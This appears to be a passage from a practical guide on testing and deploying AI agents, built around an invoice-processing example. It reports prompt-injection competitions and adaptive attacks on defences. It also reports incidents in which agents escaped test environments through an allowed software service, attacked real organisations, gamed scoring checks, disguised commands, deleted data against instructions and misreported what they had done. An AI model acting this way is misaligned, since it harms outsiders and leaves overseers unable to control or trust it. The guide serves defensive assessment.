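An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, with a success rate of p per try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

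| Success rate per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a thief can send 1,000. The attempts are rarely independent, though. Resending a message that the agent always resists achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. A clerk who sees 100 strange invoices from unknown senders in one morning should become suspicious, but this works only if the company shows failed attempts to a person.

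### Two public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the most useful recent figures. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent did a harmless job, such as checking email or reviewing code, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it read. To win, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, give no sign of it in its final message to the user.

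The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used business tools, like the invoice agent, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents.

These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. Dividing the successes by the submissions would give 12.8% instead of 3.2%. A buyer who compares two suppliers' attack success rates should first check that both suppliers counted attempts the same way.

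An average success rate also doesn't show where a model is weak. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 80% of the scenarios would have produced at least one success, but only 13 of the 37 (35%) did. This comparison is rough because the attempts were not spread evenly, but it suggests that the model was quite vulnerable in some situations and much less so in others. The invoice company would need to know which kind of situation its own work resembles.

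Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single planted message can do, not as a forecast. Attackers in the competition could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess. But a real attacker could send another message after seeing the agent's reply, which the competition didn't allow. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning turned off.

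An earlier and larger competition had a similar overall result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate was 27.1% for instructions planted in outside material and 5.7% for harmful requests made directly to the agent. These averages were calculated on a different basis from the 3.4%, so they can be compared only with each other. They suggest that a supplier who tests only what users type into the system will miss the more dangerous route of attack.

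The researchers then reran a selection of the attacks. These succeeded against most models in nearly every scenario within ten queries, including models that hadn't been in the competition. Finding a good attack took skill and many failures, but someone who already has a collection of working attacks can use them without either. Attacks were also reusable in the later competition, where a single participant wrote every version of the most widely effective attack. It succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording.

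### Why models still follow planted instructions

Prompt injection persists because a language model receives its instructions and any document it reads, such as an invoice, as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model processes the markers like any other text, and only its training determines how much weight each part gets. Nothing in the model's computation prevents words in the invoice from affecting an agent's next action.

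Database software avoids a similar problem by letting a programmer send a command separately from data such as a customer's name, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation. The company can't tell the agent to ignore the whole invoice either, because the agent needs the amount, the due date and perhaps a note about which order to match. The agent has to work out from the meaning which sentences are information to use and which are orders to ignore. Training makes it better at this on average, but can't guarantee that it will be right about wording that nobody has tried.

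Because one attack worked against nine models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in something the models share, probably the way developers train them to follow instructions. General ability offered little protection. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a difficult science test were attacked successfully slightly less often, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better.

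Suppliers often add a defence around or inside the model and report that it stops nearly all attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search programs and, in a separate contest, from more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

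One of the defences marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The attacks' success rate was as low as 1% when they came from a fixed list of known attacks, but above 95% against both defences when a search program could adjust them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. An ordinary invoice thief probably wouldn't succeed 95% of the time. Still, a supplier's claim to block 99% of attacks may refer only to attacks already published. The invoice company should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and could adapt their attacks to it.

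### Testing refusals and testing permissions

Suppose testers plant an instruction to change a supplier's bank account, and the agent ignores it in all 200 attempts. The company still doesn't know whether the supplier database would have rejected the change if the agent had obeyed. SC Media, a security news outlet, warns in an advisory that many organisations test only how the model responds and assume that the limits around it hold. It recommends also testing those limits as if the model were cooperating with the attacker.

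The invoice company therefore needs two tests. For the first, testers plant instructions in invoices and count how often the agent tries to carry them out. As in the reliability tests, they should judge the agent by what it did, here its tool calls, rather than by its closing message. In the 2026 competition, the closing message looked normal after thousands of successful attacks. Testers should also repeat any attack that succeeds, because one success doesn't show how reliably it works. Many attacks in the competition failed when researchers reran them on the same model.

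In the second test, a tester signs in to a copy of the company's systems with the agent's credentials and sends each request directly, without using the model.

| Request sent with the agent's credentials (illustrative) | What the company wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | Rejection | The payment system rejects it |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Rejection | The supplier database accepts it |
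| Draft a payment to an account that is not on file | Rejection | The account check blocks it |
| Mark a false invoice as matched | The agent needs this permission for its job | The purchasing database accepts it |

The second row is a serious failure, however well the agent did in the first test. The company can correct it by removing the permission, then send the request again to check that it is refused. This check doesn't need 300 trials, because ordinary access controls treat the same request the same way until someone changes them, however persuasive the thief's email is. The account check in the third row is useful only after this correction, because until then the agent can change the number that the check relies on.

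The last row is different because the company can't stop the agent marking invoices as matched without losing most of the benefit of having it. Here the company depends on the agent's resistance to planted instructions and on whatever independent check follows. A model that gives way in 0.5% of attempts would be worth choosing over one that gives way in 8.5%, but neither rate is low enough to rely on alone.

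The first test is worth paying for, even though all the models in the competitions sometimes failed it. For payments and bank details, it makes sense for a company to assume that its agent will obey an attacker, and to spend its budget on permissions. Dziemian and colleagues similarly recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. But permissions can't settle whether an invoice is genuine, so the company also needs the first test to measure how often a planted sentence changes the agent's judgement.

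The company should also ask for a report that lists every permission and the result of testing it. SC Media's advisory points out that testers usually organise their reports by type of attack. Such a report can show that the agent passed a prompt injection test without showing whether anyone tried to change a bank account directly.

### Tests that reached real systems

Some adversarial tests measure how well a model can break into computers. Developers run them without the model's usual safeguards, in environments that are supposed to be isolated from real systems. In 2026, the isolation failed in several of these environments, and the models attacked real organisations.

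Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

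In the first incident, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

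Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values and aims. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for a model that recognised a real target and carried on. The company's later assessment put more emphasis on the models' conduct. It identified recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

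In an update on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, after finding that its first search had missed some transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, found no more cases. The original figure of six runs in 141,006 was therefore the number that one automated search had found, not a measured rate of such failures.

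Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that this wasn't a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment, and that it had no open issues. Three large developers had depended on the same tester's settings, so an organisation that hires a respected specialist still needs to check the specialist's settings.

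Closing the connection by default wouldn't prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

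The July attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, began in an environment that OpenAI was running to test models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the environment blocked direct internet access but let agents install software through an internal service. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet through it. They then used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded four private code repositories.

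OpenAI invited three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the software service. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

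Faults in the test contributed to this. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in question, and agents given these tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

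Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it, so they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to beat the test rather than do the tasks, so their scores would have been a poor measure of hacking ability.

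The agents also tampered with the evidence by disguising some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

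People missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the software service improperly, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

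The attack also shows a limit of permission tests. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through a service it was allowed to use. The invoice company's second test should therefore include the programs its agent is allowed to use, such as the one that extracts text from PDFs. Few finance departments could find an unknown flaw in such a program, but they can check whether it needs to connect to the internet or the payment system.

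OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised the surrounding systems during the same tasks. Using ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it measures what the model tends to do, not what the controls around it would permit. It does show that results for a model without safeguards may be a poor guide to the product a customer buys. A test of the finished product also won't show what the model could do if a safeguard failed.

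A test at the invoice company would be much less risky, but its agent can still send emails and draft payments. If the testers invent a supplier whose web address belongs to a real business, the agent may email that business about a debt that doesn't exist. Before the agent runs, someone should try to send an email and reach the live payment system from inside the test environment, and confirm that both attempts fail. The testers should also tell the agent which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks a clear statement like this would probably have kept its models off the internet.

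### Records a buyer should ask for

Most companies will pay someone else to run adversarial tests, and may learn months later that the test environment had a fault. A commentary at SC Media argues that a buyer should get a dated record of every run, detailed enough to show whether a fault discovered later affected that run. The table is based on the commentary's list and adds the number of attempts, because a success rate means little without it. It also adds whether the testers could adapt their attacks and whether the logs were protected from the agent under test.

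| Record | What the buyer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Date and version of the test software | Whether its own runs used a version that later proved faulty |
| Network rules actually in force | Whether the agent could reach the internet or a live system |
| List of targets, with a check of their names | Whether the test could have touched a real outsider |
| Model version, standing instructions and safeguards | Whether the testers examined the system that the buyer uses |
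| Whether other customers shared the environment | Whether a fault in someone else's test matters to it |
| All attempts, including failures, and whether the testers could adapt | How much effort lies behind the success rate |
| Reference number for the logs, stored where the agent can't alter them | What the agent did, if anyone needs to look again |

The network record should show the settings during the run. A contract promising an isolated environment would not have helped in the Irregular cases, where everyone involved thought the environment was isolated.

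The commentary also recommends two contract terms. The tester should have to tell the buyer about any serious fault in an environment the buyer's tests used, even if another customer's test revealed it. The buyer should also be able to ask which of its past runs the fault affected. These are one contributor's proposals, and testers may resist them or charge for them, but Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts shows how much work can be needed without records of which runs a fault affected.

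Even the cause of the Irregular incidents is hard to establish from outside. According to the commentary, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. The companies may mean different things by "scenario". Either way, another customer would need the records of its own runs to find out whether the fault had affected those runs.

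## What reports and logs from real use reveal

In ordinary use, an agent encounters situations that no tester foresaw, and its mistakes can affect real files, customers and money. Some of the people it harms publicly describe what happened, and an organisation that keeps good logs can find the agent's failures in its own systems before anyone complains.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the first systematic study of agents misusing their access to files. The study covers agents that write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. These run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, and may carry out hundreds of operations in one session.

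The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on those 100 and reviewed its work.

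Among the 207 incidents and demonstrations, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked passwords or other secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. In 40% of cases with a known outcome, at least some of the loss was permanent.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | It took a wrong action (130), did not follow an instruction (56) or obeyed an attacker's planted text (21) |
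| The software around the model | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147), or its fixed rules were too loose or too strict (130) |
| Review by the user | 105 | The user had switched on automatic approval (80), or the request for approval was uninformative (31) |

One report can have several causes, so the rows add up to more than 290. The counts also include the 83 weaknesses, so they are not shares of actual accidents.

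An adopter can do the most about the problem in the second row. In 77 reports, the software restricted the agent's built-in functions for reading or changing files, but the agent could do the same things by running an operating system command. The invoice company could make a similar mistake by blocking the screen for editing supplier records but leaving the agent able to upload a spreadsheet of changes. Strict rules can also backfire by prompting users to turn them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

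In the 80 reports with automatic approval, nobody looked at the action. Some users choose this setting, known as "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In the other group, users saw a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The two groups add up to 111, so at least six reports belong to both. These figures are therefore not a count of careless reviewers. They also don't measure how often an attentive person with a clear request would catch a harmful action, and measuring that would take an experiment.

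### Four cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using an agent from the company Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the development version of the app used the live database, so the agent could change it, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The team declared a freeze on changes and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered databases, and SaaStr got its data back.

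Separate databases for development and live use would have prevented the deletion, no matter how little effect the warnings had. Replit announced this separation within 72 hours, and its *Data recovery* now describes how to restore each database. SaaStr still doubts that users can enforce a real freeze on Replit.

An instruction also failed to protect Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The assistant had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. But it could delete messages, and when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200. She could not stop it from her phone and had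 to run to the computer.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when the software shortens the record of a long session to fit the model's input limit. Compaction may have removed her instruction, as it removed instructions in 28 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied. A better model alone would not solve that problem, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer receives. Permission to read and label messages, but not to delete them, would have protected her email.

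According to Information Age, an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes, then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tried cancelling the place of the customer at the top of the list. This removed that customer, and the agent told the man he had moved from fourth to third. The booking software reportedly did not check whether the person cancelling a place was the one who held it.

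Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes his second request as an instruction rather than a question. If so, the agent had permission to try but chose a method he had not approved. If he only asked whether the agent could do it, the agent had no permission to act at all. The gym's software should have refused in either case. He had no control over that software, but he could have required the agent to ask before doing anything that affected another customer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review an agent's actions particularly in such cases.

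Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent could delete files as well as edit them, and he came back to a message saying it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. If he had given the agent a copy of the notes in a separate folder, the originals would have been safe.

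### What a collection of cases leaves out

Of the 290 reports, 97 concern Claude Code and 61 concern Codex. This doesn't show that Codex is safer, because nobody has counted how often people used each one. If two products are equally safe, the one with twice as many users will probably attract about twice as many reports.

The reports are also not a representative sample of failures. Most come from programmers, who give agents wide access and know where to report a fault. An accounts department whose agent pays the wrong supplier is less likely to report it. In the file-damage study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known, but that figure probably overstates how visible such failures are, because people can't report harm they never notice. A company would notice a deleted database the same day but might never notice an invoice wrongly marked as matched.

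People who explain what caused an incident often have a stake in the explanation. The gym user works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age found considerable public scepticism about his story. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the publication that other agent software could have done the same and that the latest leading models usually refuse such requests. Both claims may be true, but they also shift blame away from his product.

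Such accounts can differ widely, as they do in a more recent case. In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but did not entirely rule out AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports both accounts, but its opening sentence presents the agent's responsibility as fact. The case is poor evidence about agents until someone publishes the server's logs, but it is better evidence about backups, since even TV4 admits that its own failed.

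### Incident databases and suppliers' figures

Incident databases make such cases easier to find. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page groups five reports of the Replit deletion as one incident, so it isn't counted five times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries, which lists the gym case as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). Steinberger noted that nobody had specified the exact model, so other Claude users can't tell whether the case involved the version they have.

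For the invoice company, these databases are most useful for finding failure modes. It could search them for incidents involving agents with access to email, payments or customer records, and add any new failure modes to its failure analysis. The databases collect press reports, which miss some incidents, so a rising total could mean more accidents, more agents in use or more press interest.

The security company Cyera has published one of the larger counts, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news item about the study, Cyera went through 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded real damage in 137 of them, including 65 in which an agent had deleted data. RIAMO does not explain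 how the 137 relate to the 188, so the total may depend on what Cyera counts as damage.

Cyera also estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The company sells products that control what agents can access. Its estimate also depends on the person understanding the request and refusing it, and the reports of uninformative requests give some reason to doubt that this would have happened.

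Suppliers can count things that public reports leave out, because they have data on ordinary sessions as well as accidents. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade article, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. It is hard to tell from this figure alone how well they judge the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a reviewer who refused three at random would have the same approval rate as one who refused only the three harmful ones.

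The same article compares manual approval with an automatic mode that Anthropic introduced in March 2026, in which a separate program checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The comparison covers harmful actions that the user had not asked for and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figures were 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in automatic mode. @IT doesn't state what these are percentages of, so readers can't convert them into accidents per session. The two groups may also have differed, because automatic mode was optional at first and users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

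### What the company's own logs should hold

An organisation's own logs cover successes as well as failures, so it can use them to count how often the system was used, which public cases don't show. The company in the example needs to log at least five kinds of entry for each invoice.

| Entry | For one invoice (illustrative) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email and attachment as they arrived, with sender and time | Did someone plant instructions in the invoice? |
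| Version | The model snapshot, standing instructions and tool versions | Did the failures begin with an update? |
| Tool calls | "Open order 4417", then "create draft payment, £1,480" | Did the agent open the order before it marked the invoice as matched? |
| Results | The order as the database returned it, and the old and new contents of any field that changed | What did the action actually do? |
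| Approval | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen showed, or which rule approved it automatically | Did a person see this payment? |

The company needs a log of results as well as tool calls because a command may not show its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs an ordinary command to build a program. A malicious component in the program then reads the user's secret login key and changes the computer's settings. A log of commands would show only a routine build. Similarly, staff could not restore a supplier's old account number from an entry such as "edited supplier 212".

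The approval entry should show whether a person made the decision or a setting applied it automatically. If one click released 1,000 payments, the log should show one click, not 1,000 approvals. The logs will contain suppliers' bank details and prices, so the company should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Checking the agent's account against other records

As in the tests, an agent's own summary of its work can't replace these entries. In the file-damage study's cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Zhong and colleagues call the false accounts lies. A language model can produce a false statement without any intention to deceive, but the statement would still mislead the invoice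 company.

An agent's detailed apology is also weak evidence of why it failed. In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, according to the account the company's founder published as lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. But the agent wrote this explanation afterwards, and it may not match whatever led to the deletion. Accounts of the Replit agent's reasoning also differ. SaaStr writes that it "panicked", while @IT reports that it judged recreating the database tables to be the cleanest fix. The commands it ran and the data it deleted are much easier to establish than its reasoning.

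The company should therefore compare the agent's account with records that the agent can't change. These might include the payment system's list of drafts, the mail server's list of sent messages and the purchasing database's record of who opened which order. Suppose the agent reports matching 960 invoices in a week, each to a different order, but the database shows that it opened only 945 orders. It must have marked at least 15 invoices as matched without opening the order.

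Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that keeps a record of this kind for files. It sits between the agent and the disk, keeps a journal of what changed, and holds back every change until the user accepts it. The agent can't accept its own changes. Many programmers already track changes with a program called Git, but it covers only selected files and keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

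The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Because the agents could see what each command had changed, they noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. The developers ran these tests themselves. The method works only for changes that can be held back, so it can't undo an email that has already reached a competitor.

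Even complete logs can't reveal every wrong judgement. If the agent opens the right order but misreads it, the log entries look normal. To find such mistakes, a clerk has to process a random sample of the invoices again without seeing the agent's answers. At 50 invoices a week, the sample would reach 300 in six weeks. If the clerk found no mistakes by the agent in those 300, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 1%.

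### Widening the agent's work in stages

In a staged deployment, the adopter gives the agent a small part of the work and extends its role only if the results justify it. After the trial in which the agent and a clerk handle the same invoices, the invoice company might let the agent draft real payments for typed invoices under £500 from 20 established suppliers, with the clerk checking every payment. If the clerk found no errors in 300 payments, the company could raise the limit to £5,000 and have the clerk check a random sample.

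Yue's weeks of good results on a small inbox gave no evidence of how the agent would behave in a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction. The company should therefore run its agent at full volume for a few days before the drafts can reach the payment system. It should also expand the agent's work in only one way at a time. If it adds foreign suppliers and doubles the volume in the same week, it will have trouble working out which change caused a new failure.

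The company should test its stop button and its backups before each stage. Yue's attempts to stop the agent from her phone failed, and the founder's backups disappeared along with the database. In the example, someone should switch the agent off halfway through a batch, check that it stops, and restore the previous day's supplier list from a copy the agent can't reach.

The company should also write down in advance which failures would end a stage, such as a single payment to an unconfirmed account or more than two wrong amounts in 300 invoices. Otherwise, staff who have got used to the agent's help may excuse each failure.

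SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and get more as they prove reliable. This is sensible for frequent tasks but works badly for rare ones. The invoice company's supplier list changes about six times a week, so it would take 50 weeks to observe 300 changes. If the agent handled all of them correctly, its failure rate would probably be below about 1%, which still allows about three false changes a year, and each could cost £60,000. The company should not let the agent change bank details just because it has copied amounts correctly.

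### Changes that call for a new assessment

A new model is only one of the changes after which the company should repeat part of its assessment.

| Change | What the invoice company should repeat (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| A new model, new standing instructions or new software around the model | The small fixed set of test invoices, then the planted-instruction tests |
| A new tool, permission or connection | The failure analysis, and direct requests with the agent's credentials for everything it should not be able to do |
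| A new kind of invoice or a much larger volume | A reliability test on the new kind, or a trial at the new volume with the drafts held back |
| A different approval setting | A check of which actions now go ahead without a person |
| An update to the purchasing database or payment system | The tests with changed data formats and tool faults |
| A new use for the agent's output, such as a cash forecast | The inventory, and the estimate of what an error would cost |
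| A serious failure here, or at another organisation with a similar agent | The failure analysis, and a search of the logs for the same pattern |
| More errors in the clerk's weekly sample | The comparison between the agent and a clerk on live invoices |

A vendor can change the approval setting without the adopter deciding anything. @IT reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic mode the default on three of Claude Code's subscription plans. A company that had relied on a person approving the agent's actions would need to check its settings, even if automatic mode turned out to be safer.

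Different people will hear about these changes. The finance department will know about a new kind of invoice and the IT department about a new tool, but perhaps only the supplier will know that the agent's standing instructions have changed. The company should make one person responsible for collecting this news and authorise them to send the agent back to an earlier stage.

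## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

The invoice company's logs can show who approved a payment and what was on the screen, but not whether that person would have stopped a false one. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and measuring the share of wrong ones they catch, called the detection rate. In most experiments so far, this rate has been well below what people seem to expect from an approval step.

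### Eighteen actions, seven of them overreach

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

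Each participant worked under one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

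| Design | Overreach people approved when asked | Overreach that went ahead | Requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 40.3% | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 46.1% | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 66.8% | 60.4% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who approved each action therefore had a detection rate of about 60%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

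Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which postponed decisions that such rules are meant to settle before the agent acts. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules, people had personally approved 133. Every request for private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate request, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and wanting to judge each case was reasonable, but they didn't judge the requests very strictly when they came.

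Participants approved nearly half of the cases of overreach, even though the automated review had picked out every one and they knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. A company that adds a good detector in front of its approver could lose much of the benefit if the approver also lets these actions through.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the user might welcome it. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would find helpful. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls to about 32%. The 35% who let the assistant delete the timesheet and the 35% who let it read private messages are harder to explain this way.

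The session took about 11 minutes and didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan later added some people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar among those assigned at random. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor test of an approval step.

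### Watching an agent work

Some products let the user watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of supervision on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as pre-selected consent boxes or hidden information. In one example, an agent had to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question made it think it also had to accept personalised advertising, so it ticked the box without asking the user.

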